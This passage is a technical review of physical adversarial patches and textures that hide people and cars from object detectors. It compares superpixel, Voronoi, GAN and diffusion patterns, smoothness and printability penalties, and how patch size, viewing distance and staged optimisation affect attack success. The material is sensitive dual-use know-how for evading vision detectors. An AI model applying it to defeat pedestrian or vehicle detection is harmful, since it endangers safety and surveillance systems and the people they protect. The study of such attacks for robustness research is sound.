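Mean AP was 0.73 without a patch, 0.74 with plain grey patches and 0.46 with the original optimised patches. Patches rebuilt from two components gave 0.63, those from eight gave 0.58 and those from 256 gave 0.51. Eight numbers per patch therefore preserve a little over half of the effect, and the next 248 add only about another quarter. These figures probably understate what the components can do, because Bayer and colleagues chose the weights to reproduce existing patches and did not optimise them against the detector. The choice of components also matters a lot. When the components were computed from just two patches, the rebuilt patches averaged 0.52, almost as effective as with 256 components, apparently because many of them resembled one of the two originals.

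*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) uses the SLIC algorithm to group pixels that are close in position and colour into superpixels, then gives each superpixel its average colour. The patch therefore has no detail finer than a superpixel. Such detail would blur away at a distance anyway. Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before the optimisation, whereas Bagley and colleagues run it again at every step.

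A pixel either belongs to a group or does not, so the grouping has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore treat the groups as fixed while they differentiate. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 wherever a pixel (row) belongs to a superpixel (column), and let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of one over each superpixel's size. For each colour channel, the derivative of the clustered patch $\hat{C}$ with respect to the underlying pixels $C$ is

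$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top}.$$

Every pixel receives the average gradient of its superpixel, so the loss changes the colours directly. The boundaries move only when SLIC regroups the pixels after their colours have changed.

The attack was weak with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, and using more than that did not improve it further. In a digital test on YOLOv2, where the unpatched AP is 100 by construction, two superpixel patches lowered AP to 22.23 and 16.28, while the 2019 patch, with unconstrained pixels, lowered it to 24.97. Applying the clustering only after optimisation gave an AP of 30.64, so the constraint does seem to be needed during optimisation.

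In that comparison, a restricted pattern beat free pixels, but the evidence is weak. The superpixel patches came from a sweep over 36 cluster counts, three SLIC settings and two TV weights, while the free-pixel attack had no comparable sweep. If Bagley and colleagues picked the two patches for their scores, some of the gap is due to luck. The results on other detectors are mixed. The superpixel patches were better on the medium-sized YOLOv5 (62.36 and 66.48, against 74.14 for free pixels) but worse on the small one (37.73 and 44.20, against 33.25).

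### Voronoi cells with a fixed palette

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a much tighter constraint, in which the pattern is a Voronoi diagram. This divides a surface into cells, each made up of the points nearest to one seed. Each seed has a fixed colour from a camouflage palette, and the optimiser can only move the seeds. With 256 seeds, it adjusts 512 coordinates, compared with 196,608 colour values for free pixels at the same 256 × 256 resolution. The pattern always consists of straight-edged polygons in the chosen colours, so the attack needs no smoothness or colour penalty.

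If each pixel simply took the colour of its nearest seed, a small movement of the seeds would usually change nothing and there would be no gradient. The researchers therefore blend the colours $c_i$ according to the distance $d_i(p)$ from pixel $p$ to seed $i$:

$$f(p) = \sum_i w_i(p)\, c_i, \qquad w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}.$$

$\tau$ is set to 0.001, so the nearest seed gets almost all the weight except very close to a boundary. The gradient therefore comes mainly from boundary pixels, where moving a seed changes the mixture.

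They optimised patterns against YOLOv10 in two ways. In one, they pasted a patch onto people in the INRIA photographs. In the other, they used 3DPeople, a dataset of computer-rendered people that marks which pixels are clothing, and covered the clothes with the pattern. They then tested each kind of pattern in both roles. The table shows the range of AP over five palettes. (This AP is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is stricter than the usual one.)

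| Test | Random seeds | Optimised as a pasted patch | Optimised as clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted onto people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Covering the clothes of rendered people | 0.86–0.89 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.38–0.51 |

The Voronoi pattern hardly works as a pasted patch but works well as clothing, provided the optimisation also treated it as clothing. The larger covered area therefore does not explain the result by itself. The two sets of training images also differ, and the researchers suspect that INRIA is too small. All of these tests were digital. The study includes no free-pixel result for the clothing, so it is unclear how much the constraint weakens the attack in that case.

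In one experiment, the researchers kept every seed in the finished clothing patterns where it was and replaced the whole palette with one of the other four. Every pattern lost its effect and performed about as well as one with random seeds. Random seeds in the original colours were also ineffective, leaving AP at 0.59 to 0.70 on the original 3DPeople scenes, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 after optimisation. The effect therefore needs particular colours in particular places. This makes sense if the detector responds to the contrast across each edge, because a new palette keeps the edges but can weaken or reverse the contrast.

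Changing only one colour weakened the attack less. In a pattern with the Forest Spring palette, making a dark green much lighter raised AP by about 0.17, while making it more saturated had almost no effect. Shifting another green towards cyan strengthened the attack, which is possible because the colours were not optimised.

The swap does not prove that layouts are always tied to one palette, because the researchers optimised each layout for only one. Averaging the loss over several palettes, as in EOT, might give a layout that survives recolouring but is somewhat weaker. A swap that preserved the brightness of every cell could show whether brightness or hue matters more. Printing falls between the two experiments, since a printer shifts all the colours at once, but usually by less than a change of palette does.

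### Pictures from an image generator

A pretrained image generator can also serve as $g$. The optimiser then adjusts the generator's input, called the latent, and the pattern stays close to the kinds of picture the generator has learned to make. NAP, an attack from 2021, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a picture in one pass. More recent attacks use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt.

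*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the fixed prompt "a dog, 8k" and optimises the starting noise and a second input, the embedding that normally represents an empty prompt. Changing the noise directly tended to spoil the picture, so *AdvLogo* changes the noise's Fourier transform instead. Each frequency component spreads over the whole latent, so changing one disturbs the latent less in any one place. *AdvLogo* also limits how far each component can move.

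Backpropagating through all 20 denoising steps would take a lot of memory. Miao and colleagues keep the exact derivative for the first step only and treat the noise predicted in the later steps as constant, which reduces those steps to a single scale factor. The gradient is therefore approximate, so some of the weakness of such patches may come from the search rather than the generator.

With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, an unoptimised dog picture left AP at 67.52. Optimising only the embedding lowered it to 61.40, optimising only the noise lowered it to 39.82, and optimising both lowered it to 37.60. Optimising the embedding as well as the noise helped more on six other detectors, where it lowered the average AP from 55.42 to 44.13.

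In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) start from a picture that the user chooses. They run the diffusion process backwards to find a latent that reproduces the picture, but stop after 25 of the usual 50 steps. The optimiser can then change each number in that latent by at most 0.5. Generating the patch from this halfway point leaves fewer steps in which a small change can grow into a different picture. A mask also lets them cut the patch to the outline of the object, although the group found with noise patches that irregular shapes hide people less well than squares of the same area.

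### Covering a 3D object

The usual way to wrap a flat texture image around a vehicle's curved surface is a UV map, which assigns every point on the surface its own location in the image. The optimiser can then put one pattern on the doors and another on the roof. However, each map is specific to one 3D model, so the same image will not automatically fit another model.

The alternative is to repeat one small tile over the whole object. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does this with triplanar mapping, which projects the tile from three directions and uses the orientation of the surface to decide which projection applies where. This rules out patterns designed for a particular part of the car, but it lets the optimiser work on several cars at once. *ACTIVE* used five car models for optimisation and five others for testing.

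An earlier attack, DTA, also repeated a tile but projected it more crudely, so the pattern was slightly misplaced on curved parts. Replacing that projection with triplanar mapping lowered YOLOv3's AP for cars from 59 to 46, averaged over five versions of the loss. It also reduced the gap between the image used in the optimisation and a full rendering in a game engine, although ACTIVE's improved renderer contributed too. ACTIVE's AP rose from 1.28 in the optimisation image to 7.29 in the full rendering, whereas DTA's rose from 16.91 to 41.95.

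In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a UV texture for an SUV, then put it on a sports car and a minibus through new UV maps without optimising it again. It still fooled the detectors in the examples they show, which gives some reason to doubt Suryanto and colleagues' argument that a texture made with a UV map is useless on another type of vehicle. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues give no success rates for the other vehicles.

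### Penalties for roughness and unprintable colours

The two standard soft constraints are the total variation (TV) penalty and the non-printability score (NPS), both part of the 2019 loss. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and NPS adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour.

TV mainly penalises repeated changes and has little effect on single sharp edges. In a row of four pixels, the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 and the gradual slope 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 both have a total difference of 1, while the alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total of 3. So the penalty removes noise but still allows large blocks of contrasting colour. Suryanto and colleagues replace each difference $d$ with $-\log(1-d)$, which penalises a sharp edge more than a gradual slope. A single jump of 0.9 adds 2.30 to their penalty, whereas three steps of 0.3 add 1.07 in total.

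Total variation (TV) penalties are usually used because printers and cameras lose fine detail, but Wu and colleagues used one to correct a side effect of their renderer. The renderer shrinks the stored patch to fit each person by linear interpolation, which computes each output pixel from only the few stored pixels nearest to it. For example, when it shrinks the patch to a fifth of its width and height, it uses at most four of every 25 stored pixels. Random placement changes which pixels are used, but some almost never are, so they receive almost no gradient from the detector and would keep their random starting colours. A small TV penalty pulls them towards the colours of their neighbours, which the detector's gradient has shaped. Wu and colleagues chose a weight just large enough to remove these outliers without visibly changing the rest of the patch.

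On a 3D object such as a car, TV smoothing can wear away the pattern on the side hidden from the camera, because the detection loss acts only on the visible side while TV smooths the entire texture. Liu and colleagues noticed this and block all updates to parts of the texture that are out of view. Without this step, the success rate on the surrogate models fell from 76.81% to 66.56%.

Ablations of the smoothness term give different results. In the superpixel study, turning TV on or off made almost no difference in digital tests. In Liu and colleagues' study, removing it lowered the success rate from 76.81% to 63.67% on the surrogates, from 82.08% to 67.90% on other convolutional detectors, and from 79.99% to 66.45% on transformer-based ones. ACTIVE reports an effect between these two. Its ablation also includes a background-colour penalty, which uses the NPS formula but replaces the printable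 colours with the most common colours in the surroundings. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for cars, which is 93.01 for an ordinary car.

| Penalties added to the detection loss | Basic pipeline | With triplanar mapping | With random image changes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.13 | 43.70 | 38.85 | 22.48 |
| Smoothness | 58.90 | 43.36 | 36.00 | 20.21 |
| Background colour | 56.17 | 42.04 | 38.66 | 24.34 |
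| Smoothness and background colour | 57.81 | 50.87 | 40.70 | 28.22 |

Smoothness alone slightly strengthens the attack in all four columns, but adding it to the background-colour penalty weakens the attack in all four. Testing smoothness in only one of these settings would have been misleading. The differences are mostly small, though, and may be partly due to chance.

A plausible explanation for the disagreement is that TV helps most when the representation allows useless fine detail. Superpixels leave no such detail for TV to remove. ACTIVE stores a coarse tile of 64 × 64 pixels. Liu and colleagues store 512 × 512 pixels, 64 times as many, and view the car from up to 40 metres away, so many of those pixels rarely affect the image. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the texture size and the TV weight together.

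There is less evidence on NPS. Giving it a very high weight would effectively restrict the patch to a fixed palette, like that of the Voronoi patterns. Bagley and colleagues dropped it because they showed their patches on a screen, which produces colours by mixing light, so a list of printable colours is irrelevant. They put the screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which kept the pose and the patch position identical for every pattern. At most distances from 2 to 9 metres, the superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than the 2019 patch did, though the results were erratic. These results don't show how well the superpixel patches would work in print, because they were optimised without NPS.

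In their digital tests, the 2019 attack gave an AP of 24.97 with NPS and 44.60 without it. This is surprising, because removing a penalty should leave the optimiser freer to attack the detector. With only one patch of each kind, the tests cannot show whether limiting the colours helped or the two runs happened to reach different solutions.

### Does a natural look cost strength?

Researchers commonly say that natural-looking patches are weaker. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) seems to settle this with a comparison in which all the optimised patches used YOLOv2 as the surrogate and covered the same area.

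| Patch | AP on YOLOv2 | Average AP on seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.75 | 74.95 |
| GAN picture (NAP) | 38.03 | 61.45 |
| Free pixels, Wu and colleagues | 33.74 | 59.42 |
| Free pixels, Thys and colleagues | 5.66 | 36.46 |
| Free pixels, T-SEA | 1.73 | 9.16 |

The training recipe can evidently matter about as much as the representation. The two older patches, by Thys and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, both have free pixels, yet they differ by 28 points. That is nearly as large as the 32 points between the GAN picture (38.03) and the patch of Thys and colleagues (5.66), and it leaves the patch of Wu and colleagues barely stronger than the GAN picture. Because the recipes here differ in their photographs, losses and schedules, the 32-point gap may not be due only to the GAN picture's natural appearance.

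Miao and colleagues compared free-pixel, GAN and diffusion patches on seven surrogates. These are the averages:

| Tested on | Free pixels | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 13.0 | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| The other six detectors | 46.8 | 59.9 | 47.9 |

The diffusion patches are much weaker than free pixels on their own surrogate but almost as strong on other detectors, and stronger there with three of the seven surrogates. This is weak evidence that free pixels overfit to the surrogate and that a realistic picture generalises better, because the free-pixel figures match, digit for digit, those that Huang and colleagues had published for the 2019 recipe. Huang and colleagues also showed that free pixels do far better with a smaller patch and a steadier learning rate during training, and Miao and colleagues used that smaller patch size for their own attack. With YOLOv2 as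 the surrogate, the improved free-pixel recipe lowers average AP on the same six detectors to 18.4, against 44.1 for the diffusion patch, so on that comparison restricting the patch to a realistic picture of a dog does weaken the attack.

The *BadPatch* results suggest the opposite. With YOLOv4-tiny as both surrogate and target, the diffusion patch hid people in 79.1% of cases and NAP in 78.9%, compared with 56.8% for T-SEA's free pixels. By AP, the diffusion patch is still the strongest at 9.2, but T-SEA (12.2) moves ahead of NAP (13.7). That NAP figure is hard to reconcile with the AP of 57.58 that Miao and colleagues report for NAP on the same detector and the same INRIA photographs. *BadPatch* discards detections below a confidence of 0.5, which can lower AP, and uses larger input images, but the 44-point gap for this one attack is wider than most of the differences between representations.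 Comparisons across papers therefore cannot measure how much a natural look weakens a patch.

Experiments that change only one thing within a single attack are more informative. Wang and colleagues ran their optimisation a second time, starting from the finished patch, which lets the pattern drift further from the original picture. They measured naturalness by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the patch with a description of the original picture. On YOLOv5, the second round raised the success rate from 65.6% to 69.9% and lowered the similarity from 73.2% to 60.0%. On Faster R-CNN, the success rate rose only from 37.3% to 38.5%, while the similarity fell by 12.1 points. The other two detectors showed the same trade-off. In ACTIVE, adding the background-colour penalty to the smoothness penalty in the full pipeline raised AP from 20.21 to 28.22. So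 a natural look does weaken the attack, but in these cases far less than the T-SEA table suggests.

Some of a natural patch's strength comes from the original picture rather than the optimisation. In *BadPatch*, the unoptimised pictures hid people from YOLOv5 in 35.0% of cases, compared with 15.5% for plain grey. The right control for such a patch is therefore the unoptimised picture, because a comparison with a grey square would count the picture's own effect as part of the attack's.

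Measures of naturalness are much weaker than measures of attack strength. CLIP similarity shows whether a dog still looks like a dog, and Miao and colleagues use a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. Neither shows whether a passer-by would notice the patch. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes its optimised patterns as indistinguishable from ordinary Voronoi patterns to a human observer, but reports no test with people.

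## Pattern resolution, rendered size and viewing distance

A researcher can store a pattern with any number of pixels, but the detector receives only the pixels that the pattern occupies in the camera image. From a few metres away, there may be far fewer of these than the researcher stored. This limits which patterns can work at a distance, however the researcher represents them. Papers often obscure this by using "size" or "resolution" for several different things.

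### Four kinds of size

| Quantity | What it measures | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern resolution | pixels in the stored pattern | the researcher's choice of file size |
| Printed size | centimetres on paper or fabric | printing the pattern larger or smaller |
| Detector input resolution | pixels in the whole image that the detector receives | the software that resizes the camera image |
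| Rendered size | pixels that the pattern occupies in that image | printed size, distance, lens and input resolution |

Hartnett and colleagues point out that "resolution" in aerial imagery can mean either the number of pixels in an image or the length of ground each pixel covers.

For a pattern that faces the camera, the rendered width $r$ is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{F S}{d},$$

where $S$ is the printed width, $d$ is the distance, and $F$ is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels of the detector's input. With $F = 600$, a patch 40 cm wide occupies 40 pixels at 6 metres and 20 pixels at 12 metres. Doubling the input resolution doubles $F$ and therefore $r$. Pattern resolution does not appear in the formula, because storing the same patch with more pixels only makes each of them smaller on the paper.

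Increasing the viewing distance and printing a smaller patch both reduce $r$, but only the smaller print reduces the share of the person that the patch covers, because distance shrinks the person and the patch together in the image. Pasting patches of different sizes into an unchanged photograph therefore imitates a change in print size, although it is sometimes interpreted in papers as a change in distance.

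Since $r$ depends on the ratio of $S$ to $d$, a small print photographed from nearby can stand in for a large one further away. Wu and colleagues used this to test patches cheaply by printing 20 photographs, laying paper patches on the people in them, and photographing the result. These "paper dolls" fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than large posters did. Because the printouts were faithful copies of the digital images, Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the gap between digital and physical results comes from effects of the imaging process, such as pixelation and compression.

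### What a pattern loses when it shrinks

When the renderer shrinks a pattern from 300 × 300 pixels to 40 × 40, it reduces 90,000 stored pixels to 1,600. Each rendered pixel then covers a square 7.5 stored pixels wide, or about 56 stored pixels.

Without prior smoothing, linear interpolation reads at most four stored pixels for each rendered one, so one placement uses at most 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 stored pixels, about 7% of the total. Even with random shifts and rotations, the average stored pixel gets a gradient from the detection loss in only about one placement in fourteen.

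Each pixel on a camera's sensor instead collects light from an area of the print, so it averages the 56 or so stored pixels there. If the renderer also averages, every stored pixel gets a gradient, but those under one rendered pixel get about the same gradient and change together.

This averaging limits how fine a useful pattern can be. Stripes need at least two rendered pixels per period, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. The finest stripes that can be rendered therefore have a period of 15 stored pixels, which is 2 cm on a 40 cm print. At twice the distance, the pattern is 20 pixels wide and the limit rises to 30 stored pixels, or 4 cm.

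Finer stripes can still produce a visible pattern in the simulation. Suppose the stripes have a period of 8 stored pixels and the renderer samples the pattern every 7.5 pixels without smoothing. Each sample then falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the last, so the rendered image shows false stripes with a period of 16 rendered pixels, at almost full contrast. The optimiser can use these false stripes to lower the loss, but the effect would disappear with a real camera at the same distance, which would average the real stripes to a nearly uniform grey.

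A pattern that has to work at 12 metres needs shapes a few centimetres across. Finer detail can help only at closer range, so some attacks optimise for far and near views in turn.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested how much a patch depends on fine detail by applying a low-pass filter, which removes such detail, to images with and without the patch. Under strong filtering, YOLOv3 did equally well on both. The patch suppressed detections only when the filter let enough detail through. The filter also blurred the objects, so the test does not isolate the effect of blurring the patch, but the result is consistent with this patch relying on detail that a distant camera would lose.

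Hartnett and colleagues found a much more sensitive patch. In a digital example with a detector trained on satellite images, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its width made the attack fail completely. That much shrinking removes only stripes with a period below about 2.2 stored pixels. The attack also failed when they left the patch alone and shrank the image around it, so lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. Faster R-CNN software usually rescales every image to a standard size, so the unshrunk patch may have reached the network slightly enlarged. If so, it worked only at almost exactly the size used in the optimisation. Adding random rescaling to the optimisation of some patches did not improve the results.

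Their physical tests involved a far larger change in scale. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 metres wide. The largest prints were about 1.2 metres wide, roughly one-fortieth of that width, and would have filled only about 4 × 4 pixels in such an image. The drone flew much lower than a satellite, so its images showed the prints in more detail, but Hartnett and colleagues still consider scale the most likely reason for the failure. Some of the same prints did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs.

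### How success depends on patch size

Larger patches are usually stronger. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) measured this on YOLOv3 with input images of 416 × 416 pixels. Their patch was meant to suppress every detection in the image and did not have to touch an object. They tried widths from 20 to 140 pixels and counted how many objects disappeared compared with the same image containing a plain white patch, to control for occlusion. Patches narrower than 60 pixels never exceeded 50% success. At 100 pixels (5.78% of the image), success was above 90%, and larger patches added little. However, this test used only eight images. In a separate test on 5,000 images, changing only the random seed shifted the success rate by up to 3.75 percentage points.

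Hartnett and colleagues compared patches 160 and 320 pixels wide, with random patches as controls. These are the results for a detector of cars in images taken from aircraft:

| Patch | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Random, 160 pixels | 0.40 |
| Optimised, 160 pixels | 0.19 |
| Random, 320 pixels | 0.27 |
| Optimised, 320 pixels | 0.00 |

The larger optimised patch is much stronger, but much of its advantage comes from covering more of the image. Optimisation lowered mean AP by 0.21 for the small patch and 0.27 for the large one, compared with random patches of the same size. The large patch could not have produced a bigger drop, because mean AP was already only 0.27 with the random patch. On the single-class model, trained with drone photographs, random patches of either size had no effect on mean AP, so optimisation caused the entire drop, which took mean AP to 0.02 with the larger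 patch.

In both studies a wider patch had more stored pixels, a larger rendered size and a larger share of the image, so the results do not separate the effects of these three factors. One of the shirt experiments by Wu and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They printed the YOLOv2 pattern at two scales and, in some versions, mirrored it to cover the whole shirt. The smaller patterns did worse. The mirrored versions covered the same area at both scales, so the cause was probably the smaller detail or the mismatch with the scale used in the optimisation. The experiment used only 40 photographs per shirt.

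Schack and colleagues varied a patch from 10% to 30% of the image width, both in print and digitally. Larger patches weakened detection more in both cases, but the digital patch was stronger. The size needed also depends on the object. In their tests with a patch partly covering the target, 7 cm was enough to weaken most detections, but a tennis racket needed 11 cm.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied only the patch scale, from 0.25 to 1, on 331 images. The models tested included vision-language models. Attack success generally rose with scale, though not at every step, and the ranking of the models by vulnerability stayed broadly the same.

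Success can also rise in jumps as a patch gets larger. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a patch that makes a detector report a nonexistent stop sign, but only when a sound signal disturbs the camera's stabilisation and blurs the image. Against an image classifier, success rose smoothly with patch size and was close to 100% at 64 pixels. Against YOLOv5, it jumped at 32 pixels and again at 64. They attribute the jumps to the three scales at which YOLOv5 detects objects. Each scale has its own priors for a range of box sizes, so different priors apply as the patch grows from one range into the next.

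This explanation is plausible, but the jumps may not occur in hiding attacks. The false stop sign is the patch itself, so the patch's size determines which priors respond, whereas when a patch hides a person, the person's size determines this. The blur is also a complication, because its standard strength of 8 pixels destroys much more of a 16-pixel patch than of a 64-pixel one.

### Success at different distances

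Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on road signs and household objects. When the patch faced the camera, the attack succeeded in 62.57% of photographs taken from less than 1 metre, 60.71% from 1 to 3 metres, and 24.70% from further away. The success rate stayed roughly constant up to 3 metres and then fell sharply, as one would expect if the patch had more detail than the attack needed at close range and too little further away. However, the target was an image classifier, so these distances do not apply directly to detectors.

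Simulation was also least reliable at long range in these face-on views. Beyond 3 metres, Yuan and Zhang's 3D reconstruction predicted a success rate of 42.17%, while pasting the patch into the image predicted 13.89%. They suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more when the target occupies few pixels.

Distance also affects a detector's baseline score. When Bagley and colleagues moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres from their cardboard cut-outs, the detection score tended to fall even with no patch or a patch of random noise. The effect of the optimised patches also tended to shrink, with large exceptions. A low score at 9 metres is therefore weak evidence that a patch works unless there is a control at the same distance.

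### Optimising on small images and testing on large ones

The input resolution during the optimisation can differ from the one in the test. When Wu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, they resized the training images to 250 pixels on the shorter side but tested the patches at 800 pixels. A footnote says that the lower resolution produced more effective attacks, without giving figures. One possible reason is that a small rendered size forces the optimiser to use coarse shapes, which remain visible when the patch is larger. (Huang and colleagues' smaller training patches may help for the same reason.)

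Other choices matter at least as much. The patch optimised on one version of Faster R-CNN at 250 pixels reduced that detector's AP to 23.5. The YOLOv2 patch, which Wu and colleagues had optimised at 640 × 640 pixels, was slightly more effective, reducing it to 21.5.

Cao and colleagues argue that training on low-resolution images weakens patches on high-resolution road scenes, where pedestrians are small compared with the image. The INRIA photographs average 631 × 647 pixels, while images in their seven road datasets are between about 1,230 and 1,920 pixels wide. To address this, they pad each training image to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels with a probability of 0.5. Padding adds an empty border without changing the person's size in pixels, whereas enlarging the photograph would enlarge the person too.

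The effect of the padding depends on how the detector resizes its input. If the detector scales every image to 416 pixels, a person who is 300 pixels tall in a 640-pixel image becomes 195 pixels tall without padding and 65 pixels tall with it. In such a pipeline, padding means optimising the patch at a third of its usual rendered size.

The table compares their attack with T-SEA, the method they built on. Each figure is the average, over eight surrogate models, of results on detectors not used in the optimisation.

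| Measure | INRIA | COCO | Seven road datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, T-SEA | 51.8 | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| AP, Cao and colleagues | 37.1 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Images with a person fully hidden, T-SEA | 23.4% | 32.4% | 46.1% |
| Images with a person fully hidden, Cao and colleagues | 25.0% | 32.7% | 54.7% |

These figures give only weak support to the claim that T-SEA's patches lose strength on high-resolution images. Detector AP under these patches is about the same on the road datasets as on INRIA, and the patches fully hide someone in twice as many images on the road datasets. Small pedestrians may be easier for detectors to miss, whatever covers them, and testing a control patch on each dataset would show how much of the effect is occlusion. Image resolution is also a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to attack. The two KITTI datasets have the fewest pixels per image of the seven, yet AP stayed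 highest on them for both attacks and every surrogate.

The evidence for the remedy is better. The new attack increases the share of images with a fully hidden person by 8.6 percentage points for the road images, but by only 1.6 for INRIA and 0.3 for COCO. Padding should produce this kind of difference. But the AP gain is largest on INRIA, so it probably comes more from the new loss than from padding.

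Only one experiment changes the padding alone. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, Cao and colleagues varied the padding probability from 0 to 1. The attack generally transferred better with more padding, but the results fluctuated near 1, and they chose 0.5 as the best overall. They did not compare padding with optimising directly on road photographs. They accept that the latter might give a stronger attack on such scenes, but object to the computation it requires and the risk of overfitting to street scenes that all look alike.

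### Whether more stored pixels help

If a renderer always shows the pattern at 40 × 40 pixels in the same position and averages the stored pixels properly, the detector receives 1,600 colours. A stored pattern of 40 × 40 pixels can then produce every image that a 300 × 300 one can, so the extra pixels cannot lower the loss. If the position and angle vary, a finer grid lets the optimiser place edges more precisely, which might help a little.

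Stored pixels also become useful when the camera is closer. The 40 cm patch in the earlier example is 240 pixels wide at 1 metre. The largest rendered size the attack has to handle is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the pattern resolution.

There is hardly any direct evidence on this. The closest is the plateau that Bagley and colleagues found at about 1,000 superpixels. A thousand equal squares form a grid of about 32 × 32, so the sampling argument predicts this plateau if most of the patches were 30 to 40 pixels wide in the detector's input. But the experiment limited detail rather than the number of stored pixels, and every patch started from the same random seed.

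Wu and colleagues chose 250 × 150 stored pixels because the shape resembles a torso and seemed to offer enough capacity. They did not compare alternatives. A proper comparison would store the same patch at several resolutions, keep the range of rendered sizes fixed, and repeat each run with and without smoothing. Otherwise a high-resolution pattern might do worse only because the renderer skips most of its pixels.

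## Optimising coarse structure before fine detail

A distant camera records only a pattern's broad shapes, so some researchers optimise those shapes first and add fine detail afterwards. This is one kind of staging, which means splitting the optimisation run into phases. An unstaged attack works on broad shapes and fine detail together from the start. Bayer and colleagues, for example, stored every patch at 256 × 256 pixels and, throughout the run, pasted it at random sizes between 0.3 and 0.6 of the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

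Papers use "coarse-to-fine" and similar names for procedures that change quite different things:

| What changes | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern resolution | a few large blocks of colour | many small pixels |
| Simulated distance | mostly far views | mostly near views |
| Resolution of a target image that the attack imitates | a crude copy | the full image |
| Loss | some of the terms | further terms added |

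An attack can move from coarse to fine by changing the pattern's resolution, the viewing distance or the target image in stages. Only changing the resolution limits what the pattern can contain. When an attack starts with far views, the pattern can hold fine detail from the first step, but the detector's gradient provides little information about what that detail should be. Staging the target image is used in attacks that make a model see one particular thing, so it has no direct counterpart in attacks that hide a person. Success with one of these procedures is therefore only weak evidence for the others.

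### Why far views might come first

The argument for working from far to near goes like this:

1. Distance removes a pattern's fine detail.
2. A near view can use both fine detail and coarse structure.
3. Near and far views work best with different coarse structure.
4. The optimiser should therefore settle the coarse structure for far views first, and serve near views with fine detail.

The loss of detail follows from sampling, and photographs confirm it. Some visual evidence also suggests that detail is useful in near views. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised textures for an attack on a robot. The textures had simple shapes when optimised only on far views and intricate patterns when optimised only on near views.

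In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) observed that patterns worked well at short range or at long range, but not at both. They conjectured that this was because near and far views need conflicting coarse structure. A direct test would be to optimise one pattern for each range, swap their coarse parts, and measure how much less effective each pattern becomes.

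Even if the conjecture is right, it does not follow that far views should come first. Write the pattern as $c + f$, where $c$ is the coarse part and $f$ the fine detail. The far loss depends only on $c$, while the near loss depends on both. Optimising for all distances together means solving

$$\min_{c,\,f}\; \big[ L_{\text{far}}(c) + L_{\text{near}}(c, f) \big].$$

Strict staging instead chooses the $c$ with the lowest far loss, freezes it, and then chooses $f$. It cannot end up below the joint minimum, because the joint problem allows that same $c$ too. It can easily end up above it, as in this invented example with two coarse layouts:

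| Coarse layout | Far loss | Near loss with the best detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Staging picks A for its lower far loss and is then stuck with a total of 0.7. A perfect joint search would pick B.

Strict staging can lower the total loss only when the ordinary search fails to find the joint minimum. This could well happen, because gradient methods often stop at a mediocre solution, and near views might fix the coarse layout early on in a form that is useless from far away. For staging to help, fine detail must also make up for most of what near views lose when the coarse layout is optimised for far views. If it could make up for all of that loss, near and far views would not be in conflict.

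### Full Distance Attack

Cheng, Hu and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would hide a pedestrian at any distance from about 4 to 40 metres. Their method, Full Distance Attack, uses a more realistic simulation of how distance changes a pattern's appearance, together with two techniques that they call multi-frequency optimisation. (Low frequencies are the broad areas of light and colour that survive blurring, and high frequencies are the fine texture.)

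Multi-scale cropping reduces the effect of near views on the pattern's overall layout. For these views, the program cuts a smaller piece out of the pattern and pastes it onto the person at a smaller size, so each near view affects only part of the pattern.

The other is a two-stage schedule. In stage one, most of the training images show distant pedestrians. In stage two, most show close ones, and the loss gains a term that keeps the low frequencies in place:

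$$L_{\text{stage 2}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{b} \sigma_b \,\big\lVert G_b(P_1) - G_b(P_2) \big\rVert_2 .$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary attack loss, $P_1$ is the finished pattern from stage one, and $P_2$ is the pattern the optimiser is now changing. $G_b$ is a Gaussian blur, and the sum runs over blurs of several widths. Making a whole region lighter changes its blurred version and adds a large penalty. Making alternate pixels lighter and darker adds almost none, because the blur averages the changes away. The weights $\sigma_b$ are larger for wider blurs, so the broadest shapes are the hardest to change. The optimiser can still alter the coarse structure if doing so lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$ enough.

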